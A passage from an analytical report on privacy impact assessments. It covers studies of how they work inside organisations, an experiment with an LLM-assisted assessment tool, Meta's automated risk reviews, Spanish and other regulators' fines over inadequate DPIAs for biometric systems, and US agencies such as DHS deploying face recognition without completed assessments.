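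Waldman uses internal company documents and interviews with technology workers to explain in detail how a legal duty can lose its effect inside a company. But he did not choose the companies at random, so we can't infer from the book how common the problem is.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, give more credit to the people who carry out the assessments. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008) compares two US departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents and had to write a privacy impact assessment (PIA) under the E-Government Act. The State Department, which wanted chips in passports, wrote a brief PIA that gave the risks little attention. The Department of Homeland Security, which wanted them in forms carried by foreign visitors, wrote a much more thorough one.

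Since the law was the same, Bamberger and Mulligan looked for the explanation inside the departments. Congress had given Homeland Security a chief privacy officer with expert staff, and privacy specialists worked within its programmes. The State Department had no comparable office. Their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), based on interviews in five countries, similarly argues that privacy officers in companies had the most influence where they were senior and colleagues throughout the business shared the responsibility.

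This evidence also has weaknesses, because the two departments differ in many ways besides their privacy staff and one comparison cannot separate the causes. According to Wairimu and colleagues, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed one chief privacy officer and three former employees for a later chapter on Homeland Security, and such people have reasons to think well of their office. A thorough PIA also does not necessarily make the chip safer. The State Department improved its passports by adding shielding and an access code after strong public criticism of the original plan, and its short PIA had little to do with the change.

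The two accounts can largely be reconciled because they describe different situations. Waldman describes what happens when nobody involved in the assessment can delay a product, as with the employer and its chatbot. Bamberger and Mulligan describe what can happen when somebody has that power, like the Polish head of privacy who blocks risky activities. They disagree about which situation is more common. To settle this, researchers would have to count design changes across many organisations with strong and weak privacy offices, which none of these studies did.

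### AI that helps people write an assessment

In March 2025, only one of the 29 survey respondents reported using AI for DPIAs. Language models could relieve the shortage of time and expertise, and *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment.

Twenty-four people who build AI products but are not privacy experts took part in a study of Privy, a tool for assessing privacy risks. Half used a version that included a language model, and the other half used a worksheet with the same steps and list of 12 kinds of privacy risk. Each participant assessed an idea for either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social media feature that lets users describe in words who should see a post. Participants had 25 minutes to identify three risks and 15 minutes to plan how to reduce them. The AI version suggested possible uses, misuses and risks. For safeguards,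 it offered only questions, so that participants would have to think of solutions themselves.

Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version had produced them. On their six-point scale, 3 means "slightly disagree" and 4 means "slightly agree".

| Statement | AI version | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could do significant harm | 5.46 | 4.49 |
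| The plan is effective against the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is a good starting point for the product team | 4.69 | 3.42 |
| The plan is tailored to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and random assignment makes it likely that the AI caused them. This is better evidence than the interviews and surveys, but it concerns only the quality of a document. Some participants copied the model's suggestions unchanged, so part of the higher score may reflect the model's writing rather than what the participants understood. Several worried about this, and one made a point of thinking of risks before looking at the suggestions.

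The participants' own opinions were a poor guide to quality. The two groups found their versions about equally useful and gave them almost identical usability scores, 76.0 and 75.6 out of 100. Participants thought their plans dealt effectively with 56 of the 72 risks, but the experts' average rating of whether they did was 3.86, just short of "slightly agree". This is a reason to be careful with the survey by Hansen and colleagues, in which 17 of 29 respondents called their organisation's DPIAs good or very good and one called them poor.

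Lee and colleagues did not test whether a better assessment leads to a better product, and their participants had doubts. One said that leaders would decide whether to act on a risk or release the feature anyway. Another expected developers to keep such reports from management, because the reports would show what they had missed. The experiment used GPT-4.1, which is far behind the models of late 2026. A newer model would probably write a better report, but that would not make developers more willing to share it with management.

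### Meta's automated reviews

Meta has gone further and lets an AI system make many of the decisions. For years, human reviewers had to approve new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before they reached users. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, published on 31 May 2025, reported, based on internal documents, that the company intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These cover privacy and other risks, such as harm to children and the spread of false information. An agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to review the privacy of its products.

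Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an instant decision, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or those where the team wants more advice, but the team decides whether to ask for a review.

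Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It gave Fortune (2025) a similar statement, without confirming or denying the details. But the documents that NPR obtained show that the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both could be true, since a small change to a teenager's account settings may well be low-risk. In that case, the system's safety depends on sorting decisions correctly by risk, and Meta has left much of that sorting to people who want to launch.

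Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company judges them on how quickly they launch products and not mainly on privacy. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more sympathetic to automation. She said that people can only review so much in the time they have and that automation could cut duplicated work, provided that humans check the system. According to an internal announcement, decisions about products and data in the EU were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

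In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) puts the number at more than 100, while Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) reports that the company gave no number. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff that technology could now handle routine work. In March 2026 he announced in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) that AI was at the core of the risk review programme. The AI finds the legal requirements that apply to a product, fills in documents in advance and looks for problems during development. Protti wrote that teams now deal with risks faster and more accurately. Digital Watch's *New AI system improves product safety checks at Meta*, a summary of the announcement, adds that human experts remain central to the process.

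Writing for the campaign group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI is unsuited to this work. In their view, a model only repeats patterns from its training, so it cannot recognise new risks. They also argue that a model trained on Meta's past decisions would learn to approve the kinds of product that Meta has wrongly approved before. The claim about new risks is too strong, because participants in the Privy experiment used a model's suggestions to find risks they had overlooked. The point about past decisions is more serious, because a system that copies a lax reviewer will be consistently lax, but Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji do not show that Meta trained its system this way.

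The Privy results do not support Meta's approach either, because in that experiment people wrote the assessments and the AI had no power to approve anything. Meta could test its system directly by giving human reviewers a random sample of projects the system had approved, without telling them about the approval, and counting the serious risks it had missed. The company told NPR that it audits the automated decisions, but it does not appear to have published how often the auditors disagree with them.

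## Cases in which regulators judged an assessment inadequate

Controllers rarely have to file their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), so few weak ones reach a regulator. When one does, usually because somebody complained, the ruling shows what the regulator thinks the document should have contained. Spain's regulator, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), has fined an airport operator, a football club, a football league and a trade fair organiser over their DPIAs for facial recognition and other biometric systems.

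### Aena: face recognition at eight airports

Aena, which is 51% state-owned, runs Spain's main airports. It tested face recognition in Menorca, Madrid and Barcelona between 2019 and June 2022, and more than 62,000 people registered, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*. In October 2023 Aena extended the system to eight airports. Passengers registered at a kiosk that photographed their face and linked it to their identity document and boarding pass. Cameras at security, bag drops and boarding gates then recognised them. Passengers could still choose a manual check.

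Fundación Éticas, a non-profit in Barcelona, wanted to see how Aena had justified this. In June 2022 it requested the DPIA, without any confidential parts, under Spain's freedom of information law, according to the transparency authority's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, 2023). In March 2023 the foundation and a passenger complained to the AEPD. Aena halted the programme in June 2024 and told the regulator that it had blocked and deleted the stored data. On 6 November 2025 the AEPD fined Aena €10,043,002 and suspended all its biometric processing until it completes a valid DPIA.

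In Spain's official gazette, the AEPD's *Resolución de 4 de marzo de 2026* (2026) lists a fine of €10,043,002 against Aena for a single breach, of Article 35. PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures* instead reports two fines of €900,000, one for lacking a legal basis and one for not informing people properly. This account almost certainly confuses Aena with Informa D&B, a data broker that was fined €1.8 million. The broker appears in the gazette's previous list of large fines with the same two breaches (AEPD (2025)), and PPC Land's earlier report on it, *Spanish data protection authority orders business data firm to delete €1.8 million*, gives the same split into two fines of €900,000. The Aena article's description of the company's DPIAs is more reliable, since it agrees with the other reports on the main points.

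### What Aena's documents lacked

Aena had written several DPIAs. The one for the Barcelona pilot was dated June 2021. Another was dated October 2022, and Aena said it adapted the first to the AEPD's methods. Aena also claimed to have completed one in September 2023, just before the launch at eight airports. The AEPD objected to what these documents contained.

The main gap was in the necessity test. The AEPD suggested that passengers could use contactless national identity documents instead. Aena replied that these would identify people equally well but would not do enough to speed up passenger flow, which was the project's purpose. The AEPD found that the DPIA did not demonstrate this. Biometric Update lists other options that Aena failed to compare properly, including QR codes, digital boarding passes and document scans.

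An invented example shows how the comparison could have worked. Suppose 180 passengers board a flight through two gates, and each passenger needs 10 seconds for a manual check, 6 seconds with a contactless card or 5 seconds with face recognition. Boarding then takes 15 minutes, 9 minutes or 7.5 minutes. Face recognition saves 7.5 minutes compared with the manual check, but only 1.5 minutes compared with the card. A DPIA that compares face recognition only with the manual check would overstate its benefit. The airport should weigh the 1.5 minutes against the intrusion, because the card would save the other 6 minutes without storing face data.

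Aena also failed to show that the intrusion was proportionate. Unlike a staff member who looks at a passport and hands it back, Aena's system kept the biometric data together with all the information from the identity document and boarding pass, according to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025). It stored face templates (numerical descriptions of faces) in a central database and compared each passenger with many of them. A less intrusive design would let passengers keep their own template on their phone and use the camera only to check that their face matches it.

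The EU's regulators had considered the same design choice shortly before Aena stopped. In *Dictamen 11/2024, sobre el uso del reconocimiento facial*, adopted in May 2024 at the French regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted two ways of storing the templates. Either passengers hold their own template, or the airport stores it in encrypted form and only the passenger has the key.

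PPC Land reports several more defects:

- Aena did not identify which risks still lacked adequate safeguards.
- It had no plan for reviewing the DPIA, such as how often to do so, what changes would trigger a review and who was responsible.
- It relied entirely on GESTIONA, a risk assessment tool that the AEPD itself provides.
- Documents that it gave to the investigators differed from those it had used while the system was running.

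Using an official form does not guarantee that a controller is protected. The AEPD offers GESTIONA to help controllers, but it still held Aena responsible for the analysis the tool could not do.

### Aena's defence and its court challenge

In a statement on 25 November 2025, Aena (2025) said the breach concerned a "formal" obligation. It said it had written its DPIAs before the programmes began, passengers had given informed consent, and no data had leaked. It called the fine disproportionate and said it would go to court.

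During the investigation, Aena also argued that each pilot was a separate project with its own circumstances. The AEPD disagreed because the pilots all had the same purpose and identified people in the same way. Accepting the argument would have let companies avoid a thorough DPIA by splitting a large system into small trials.

Aena added that DPIA standards had developed between 2019 and 2024, and that the AEPD should judge its work by what was known at the time. This principle is reasonable but does not help Aena much. Aena acknowledged that the processing was high-risk when it first consulted the AEPD in January 2020, and it consulted the AEPD again that November. The AEPD held that Aena had known since these consultations that it must show proportionality, and had not corrected the shortcomings. The AEPD accepted that consent can provide a legal basis for using biometric data, but not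 that it removes the need for a DPIA.

The consultations also reflect badly on the regulator. The AEPD could have banned the processing, and it had known about the programme for more than three years when Aena extended it to eight airports. It did not fine Aena until almost six years after the first consultation. Other companies may conclude that consulting the regulator won't get them a clear answer and may later be used as evidence against them.

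No court ruling on Aena's challenge appears to be public yet. Aena says it wants to restart the programme as soon as possible, and a guide the AEPD published on 3 December 2026 may help it. Under the guide, according to El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), biometric access control can still be necessary even if a card or code could also identify people. The controller must check and document whether a less intrusive option would serve the same purpose equally well. Aena could therefore argue that speed matters, but it would need measurements to support this.

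Outsiders may find it hard to judge a new DPIA for themselves. The AEPD refused a request for the case file on grounds of public security, commercial interests and trade secrets, and referred the applicant to the published decision instead (*Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública*). It also stated that it had neither written nor commissioned any report or study on Aena's system, which suggests that it judged the documents without testing the technology.

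### FC Barcelona: a census by face and voice

In December 2025 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined FC Barcelona €500,000 because the club had not carried out an adequate data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using face and voice recognition on its members. In 2023 the club had asked its roughly 143,000 members to update their details in a digital census, and used the two systems to confirm their identities. Members complained that the biometric check seemed compulsory and that the club had not clearly told them they could come in person instead, according to VinciWorks' *GDPR lessons from the €500k fine against FC Barcelona*.

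According to VinciWorks, a training company, a DPIA was compulsory because the club used biometric technology on a large scale, validated people's identity automatically, and had more than 14,500 members under 18. Given these facts, Rijo's figure of 14 low risks out of 17 looks odd. Even a sensitive system can have low risks if the safeguards are good, but the club would have to explain, for example, why a stolen voice recording would do little harm to a child who will have much the same voice for decades as an adult. Without such reasons, a regulator can't tell from the ratings whether the club assessed the risks or only filled in the form.

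The in-person option also mattered for the necessity test, because it proved that the club could confirm a member's identity without biometrics. The club therefore needed to show what the face and voice checks added. It might have been able to do so, since many members live far from the stadium and impostors could exploit a weak online check. But it would then have needed to compare biometrics with other remote methods, such as a code sent by post, as well as with a visit to the office.

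The AEPD had also accused the club of breaching Article 9 of the GDPR, which bans using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment* reports that the agency dropped that charge, so the entire fine was for the DPIA. The fine could stand without the Article 9 charge because the two articles impose separate duties. Article 9 governs whether a controller may use such data, while Article 35 can require a DPIA even if everyone has agreed to take part. The AEPD had drawn the same distinction when it rejected Aena's argument about consent.

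### La Liga and the Mobile World Congress

In December 2024 the AEPD fined La Liga, Spain's professional football league, €1 million for introducing biometric entry checks at stadiums without first carrying out the required DPIA, according to Enforcement Tracker's *LIGA NACIONAL DE FÚTBOL PROFESIONAL*. La Liga replied that it did not process any fans' data and so had nothing to assess, as Biometric Update's *LaLiga disputes €1M fine from AEPD over stadium biometrics* reports. Like employers and the suppliers of hiring tools, a league that promotes a system and the clubs that operate it can each treat the DPIA as the other's job. The AEPD held the league responsible for the DPIA, but it also fined Osasuna, the first club to install such a system, €200,000.

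The GSMA, the industry association that organises the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, had a DPIA for the face recognition at its 2021 event. A speaker complained that she had to upload her passport details to attend in person. The AEPD fined the GSMA €200,000 because the DPIA was largely nominal and did not properly examine the risks or whether face recognition was necessary and proportionate.

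### Delivery riders in Italy and school laptops in Denmark

Among cases outside Spain that don't involve biometrics, an Italian one most resembles the retail chain's hiring tool. Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, used software to score its riders, and riders with high scores got first choice of working hours. Customers' ratings affected the score, so a rider could lose work because of a rude or prejudiced customer. In June 2021 the Italian regulator, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million for several breaches, including its failure to carry out a DPIA. It also ordered the company to check the accuracy of its data and to prevent the ratings from causing discrimination.

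A proper DPIA would have covered these risks before any rider lost a shift. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million over the data of more than 35,000 riders, and found that, despite the earlier ruling, they still had no adequate way to contest automated decisions.

In July 2022 the Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's laptops and software in its schools, instead of fining it. The municipality had assessed its own use of pupils' data but had left out several risks of relying on Google as a processor. The regulator suspended the ban that September so that the municipality could complete its analysis. In 2024 it ordered 53 municipalities to stop giving pupils' data to Google for purposes that had no legal basis, such as developing Google's products, and they changed their arrangements with the company. The case did not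 involve AI scoring of pupils, but the retail chain's DPIA would have the same gap if it ignored the supplier's training set.

### Five defects

| Defect | Examples | How a regulator can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | Foodinho and La Liga had no DPIA | Ask for the document |
| Assessment made after launch | Aena revised its DPIA for the Barcelona pilot in October 2022, after the pilots had ended | Compare the dates of each version with the launch date |
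| Scope too narrow | Aena treated its pilots as separate projects; Helsingør left out risks from its processor | Follow the data through the whole system |
| No real comparison with less intrusive means | Aena dismissed contactless identity documents; the GSMA did not properly examine necessity | Look for evidence of how well each alternative works |
| Unsupported scores | FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low; Aena did not show which risks lacked safeguards | Ask for the reasons behind each score |

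An official can quickly spot a missing or late DPIA. The other three defects are harder to find because the form may look complete, so the official has to understand the system well enough to notice what was left out.

The lack of a real comparison with alternatives is probably the most serious defect, since it can make the rest of the DPIA pointless. Aena defined its goal in a way that contactless documents could not meet, so its necessity test was almost certain to reject them. A regulator can check for this by asking what evidence would have led the controller to choose the alternative. If the controller can't name any, the DPIA only justifies the controller's choice.

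### What the rulings changed

| Case | Fine | Visible change |
|---|---|---|
| Aena | €10,043,002 | The system cannot restart without a valid DPIA, but Aena had already stopped it 17 months earlier |
| FC Barcelona | €500,000 | None for the 2023 census, which took place two years before the ruling |
| La Liga | €1 million | None visible; the league disputed the ruling and sought a change to the law on violence in sport |
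| GSMA | €200,000 | None visible |
| Foodinho | €2.6 million | The Garante ordered changes to the scoring, then issued a larger fine in 2024 |
| Helsingør | None | A temporary ban, and later an end to some uses of pupils' data |

When Aena deleted its database, it removed the risk that passengers' face templates would be stolen from it. The fine came later, so it cannot have caused the deletion. The investigation may have, or the EDPB's opinion, which came out only weeks before the shutdown. The €10 million fine was also small for Aena, equal to roughly 15 hours of its 2024 revenue of about €5.8 billion.

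The Danish ban put more pressure on the organisation than most of the fines did. A company can pay a fine and leave its system as it is, but a school that cannot use its laptops has to deal with the problem at once. A ban can also harm the people it is supposed to protect, in this case pupils who needed the laptops for their lessons.

### Do these fines punish paperwork?

Aena complained that the breach was "formal", which is the usual objection to such fines. Its passengers took part voluntarily, nobody showed that any data had leaked, and the company had consulted the regulator twice. The gazette lists only a breach of Article 35. If a regulator fines a company €10 million for a poor document, the company's lawyers will probably write a longer one next time, which may not make the airport any safer for passengers.

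According to the AEPD, a controller uses the DPIA to show that high-risk processing is justified. If the DPIA does not show this, nobody has established that the controller should be collecting the data at all. The duty to carry out a DPIA also has to apply before anyone is harmed, because some harm is irreversible. For example, a passenger whose facial data is stolen cannot replace her face as she could a credit card.

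This answer is convincing for Aena's necessity test, since a better comparison might have led to a system without a central database. It is less convincing for a defect such as a missing review schedule, which could hardly justify a fine of this size by itself. It also supports the suspension better than the amount of the fine. A suspension keeps the risky system off until someone has done the analysis, but a fine for a system that has already closed can only deter others, and these cases provide no evidence on whether it does.

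The AEPD itself may have doubts about relying on fines. ElHuffPost's *España es el país de la UE que más sanciona* (2026) reported in June that the agency's president, Lorenzo Cotino, was open to a new strategy that would avoid disproportionate responses to minor matters. He also pointed out that the agency's work had grown but its resources had not.

Since then, the AEPD has intervened before launch in at least three cases. In September it formally warned a company that was considering an AI tool to screen and evaluate CVs (AEPD, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026), and in October it warned two town councils about planned AI video surveillance (AEPD, 2026). Such a warning tells an organisation that its plans would probably break the law. It carries no fine and comes while the design is still easy to change, but the regulator has to learn of the project in time. Aena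 itself told the AEPD about its project in January 2020.

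## Government systems put into use before their assessments were finished

In the Spanish cases, an outside regulator read the assessment and could fine the organisation or suspend its system. US federal agencies have no such regulator, and their own privacy officers decide whether a new system needs a privacy impact assessment (PIA) and whether the finished assessment is good enough. In 2008 Bamberger and Mulligan credited the privacy office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) with unusually thorough work. In 2025 DHS gave immigration agents a face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, without writing a PIA for it.

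### From threshold analysis to published assessment

At DHS, the team behind a new system first fills in a privacy threshold analysis, a form that describes what personal data the system collects, where the data go and how long the department keeps them. Privacy officers use it to decide whether the system needs a PIA and whether it needs a system of records notice, which the Privacy Act of 1974 requires an agency to publish when it creates or changes a set of files that it searches by name, photograph or another identifier. If the system needs a PIA, the team writes one, the department's chief privacy officer approves it, and DHS normally publishes it. High-impact AI needs a separate AI impact assessment, which the White House budget office introduced in 2024 and kept in its 2025 memo.

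An agency can get around each of these steps:

| Step | How an agency can avoid it |
|---|---|
| Threshold analysis | It keeps the form secret, so outsiders cannot challenge the decision |
| New PIA | Its privacy officers accept a PIA written for an older system |
| Central approval | The department leaves the decision to the agency that wants the system |
| AI impact assessment | Officials decide that the AI is not high-impact, call it a pilot or waive the requirement |

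An agency can often reasonably rely on an older PIA, but only if it covers the same people and the same risks. For example, a new PIA would add little if an agency replaces one database program with another that holds the same records for the same purpose.

### How DHS approved Mobile Fortify

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed the phone app Mobile Fortify, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use on the street. Both agencies are part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). An agent photographs someone's face, and CBP's systems search for a match in government records. If they find none, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints. The app can return a name, date of birth, family relationships and possible citizenship status. It draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2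 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

The CBP and ICE privacy officers called the app "privacy sensitive" in the threshold analysis and found that it required both a PIA and a system of records notice, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. But they also decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient", as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and 24 other organisations pointed out in a letter to DHS. ICE therefore launched the app without a PIA of its own.

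One of the documents they relied on was a 2019 privacy impact assessment (PIA) for ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database. It covers taking biometric data from people whom ICE is investigating or may deport, so ICE usually has a name and wants to confirm it. But in a leaked email, ICE told its officers to use Mobile Fortify, its facial recognition app, on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Those people may be US citizens, and they cannot refuse the scan. CBP keeps their photographs for 15 years even if it finds no match. The app's main new risks are to passers-by, and the 2019 PIA does not address them.

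Each scan creates a new record in DHS databases, often about someone who was not in them for immigration reasons. This weakens the case DHS could make that the app doesn't need its own PIA because it only gives agents a new way to search databases that already have PIAs, and stores nothing on the phone. The department has also written separate PIAs for apps before, including one for CBP One, which the public could use for various CBP services (DHS, 2021). The CBP One PIA did not guarantee a good product. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* reports that critics, including the department's own inspector general, complained of many failings, such as trouble recognising darker-skinned migrants.

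The rules around the app also changed while DHS was preparing it. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) against DHS alleges that the department rescinded two policies in February 2025. One, a 2023 directive on face recognition, barred agents from using a match as the sole basis for enforcement. The other, a 2016 privacy policy for mobile apps, required a written justification for collecting sensitive data. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the threshold analysis to 1 February, when both policies would still have applied, but EPIC's letter dates it to 12 May, when neither did. There may have been more than one version. ICE began using the app on 20 May.

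According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED magazine reviewed records showing that DHS approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews. That would have left the decision to privacy officers at the two agencies that wanted the app. Biometric Update reports that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that examines security programmes, had also lost most of its members and much of its capacity to investigate.

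The public learned about the app from emails leaked to the news site 404 Media in June 2025, and about the threshold analysis from a freedom of information request. In December 2025 the DHS privacy office reportedly ordered staff to label all future threshold analyses as drafts, which would exempt them from release, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts*. The department also reportedly removed several career officials at CBP who questioned whether such orders were legal. Harper writes in *The Classifieds* that the department fired the official who had authorised the release of the Mobile Fortify analysis.

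DHS has said little publicly about the app. In October 2025 it said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". Its public list of AI systems describes the app as a faster way to identify people for immigration enforcement, investigations and victim protection.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make high-impact AI comply with the budget office's rules or stop using it. In January 2026, eight months after the Mobile Fortify app launched, DHS listed it as high-impact and in use, but its AI impact assessment was unfinished (FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026)). ICE also marked the testing, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process as in progress in the app's inventory entry, DHS's *Mobile Fortify*. It wrote that it would identify possible harms during the assessment, and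 listed none in the entry. Agents had used the app about 100,000 times by early February, according to WIRED.

That month the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But GAO did not judge whether the systems were accurate or how they affected people. Assessments may also have been unfinished, since an agency can fill in every field by writing "in progress" in most of them.

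DHS dated its next update 12 June, and FedScoop reported in July that the department had just posted it. Mobile Fortify was still in use. Its entry now reads "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" under monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, but it gives no monitoring results or error rate. No AI impact assessment for the app appears to be public.

ICE seems to have kept collecting such data after the deadline. In a 21 April letter to a congressman, quoted in EPIC's complaint, ICE's acting director confirmed that agents collect biometric information from people they deal with, even those they do not arrest. He described some of these people as potentially obstructing ICE's operations.

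FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes what DHS did with other systems:

- It filled in most of the missing risk information for high-impact AI, months late.
- CBP reclassified an identity app for travellers as not high-impact, deleted the risk information it had already published and gave no reason.
- ICE relabelled a licence plate reader as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from most of the rules if they are small and short.
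- ICE retired two high-impact tools. One scored people from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases continued, and the other scored the CVs of people who applied to work for ICE.

The two retirements are the best evidence that the deadline changed what the department does, though ICE may have dropped the CV tool because its recruitment was already under scrutiny. Reclassifying a system changes only the rules that apply to it, and DHS had done this often. In January it listed 46 of its 205 active uses of AI as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, mostly on the grounds that the AI only supports a human decision. Just Security had criticised this reasoning a year earlier, when similar rules applied. CBP had exempted a system that detects people crossing the border because an agent checks its output, even though the system's purpose is to send agents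 after those people.

The deadline may matter less in future. In October 2026 DHS issued a new AI directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to Wilkinson's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). The same month, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had not met even the minimal standards of openness the Trump administration had set for itself.

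ICE also plans to offer a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand local police forces that help with immigration enforcement (Cox 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). It approved the app in the same way. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, ICE's privacy office marked the threshold analysis "sufficient currently", relied on older PIAs and approved the app for three years unless the app's use of personal data changes.

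### How often agencies skip the steps

Agencies also bypassed these steps before 2025. In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought and used location data from people's phones without first getting the PIAs approved. The inspector general partly blamed the department's privacy office for not enforcing its own policies. Bamberger and Mulligan had praised this office, but it failed to stop these purchases even while it still had its central role.

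Few sources count how often agencies comply. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 10 of 23 federal agencies had met all the AI requirements it checked, such as keeping an inventory, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Of the 20 agencies that reported using or planning to use AI, 15 had incomplete or inaccurate inventories. These gaps may help explain why PIAs go missing, since an agency is unlikely to assess a system it has not recorded, but GAO's figures do not measure how often that happens. In a 2021 report on face recognition, GAO found that 13 of 14 agencies that used outside systems in criminal investigations did not know which ones their employees were using. DHS's inspector general later found 66 uses of AI that the department had listed internally but left out of its public inventory without a formal justification.

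From October 2019, officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) searched for suspects and victims with Clearview AI, a service that had copied billions of photographs from the internet. The force did not write the PIA that Canadian government policy required, and it at first told the federal privacy commissioner that it was not using the service. The commissioner reported in June 2021 that the RCMP had broken the law by collecting information from a company that had gathered it unlawfully. The RCMP had said it used the service mainly to identify victims of online child sexual abuse, but the commissioner could link only about 6% of the searches to that work, and the force could not account for about 85%.

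A privacy impact assessment would have required the RCMP to state its purpose for using Clearview before officers had accounts, and anyone who compared that purpose with the searches could have seen that they didn't match. The RCMP disputed the legal finding but agreed to the commissioner's recommendations and set up a central programme to vet new technology. Clearview had left the Canadian market by then, so the investigation was not the only reason the searches stopped.

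### Why US courts rarely enforce the duty

A US federal court hears a case only if the person suing has standing, which means that the defendant has caused them a concrete injury that the court can remedy. EPIC's two failed lawsuits show how hard it is to establish standing when the complaint is about a missing PIA.

In 2017 a presidential commission on election fraud asked the states for their voter records, including names, addresses, dates of birth and voting history. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued because the commission had not published a privacy impact assessment (PIA). EPIC argued that it had been denied information it was entitled to and that this made it harder to inform the public. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the law protects the people whose data an agency collects. EPIC is an organisation, not a voter, so its own privacy was not at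 risk, and it could not create an injury by choosing to spend money on the issue. The judges added that halting the collection, as EPIC requested, would make it even less likely to get a PIA, because a commission that collected no data would not need one.

EPIC then became a membership organisation, which allowed it to sue on behalf of people whose data were at stake. In its next case it argued that the government had not completed adequate PIAs before adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The same court ruled against EPIC in 2019. EPIC's members had not yet answered the question, the law required the Census Bureau to keep answers confidential, and the court considered the risk of disclosure too speculative.

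These rulings make it very hard to sue over a missing PIA when the assessment would be most useful. An agency is supposed to write one before it collects any data, when nobody has yet suffered the kind of injury the court requires. After a leak or a wrongful arrest, the victim has standing, but a judge may doubt that the missing document caused the harm. The court's reasoning follows from the general rule that federal judges decide disputes between people with something at stake and do not supervise agencies. The E-Government Act gives no outside body the power to punish an agency that skips a PIA.

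EPIC filed its July 2026 lawsuit in California, outside the Washington court's territory, together with three people who say agents recorded them while they were lawfully observing immigration operations. One of them, Nicole Cleland, followed agents' cars in Minnesota in January 2026. She alleges that an agent addressed her by name, said he had facial recognition, and threatened her with arrest. Three days later, DHS cancelled her membership of Global Entry, a programme that speeds up border checks, without giving a reason. If the court accepts her account, she has a much more concrete injury than EPIC had in 2017. But the lawsuit relies mainly on the Privacy Act and the right to free speech, so a victory might not make PIAs easier to enforce.

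### Bridges v South Wales Police

South Wales Police began scanning crowds with live facial recognition in 2017. The system used cameras on police vans to compare every passing face with a watchlist, and almost immediately deleted the faces that did not match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was near the cameras while shopping in December 2017 and again at a protest in March 2018. Because of the deletion, nobody could prove that the system had scanned him, but the police did not contest his right to sue.

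Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. The court found three breaches of the law. First, the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with people's private lives lacked a proper legal basis.

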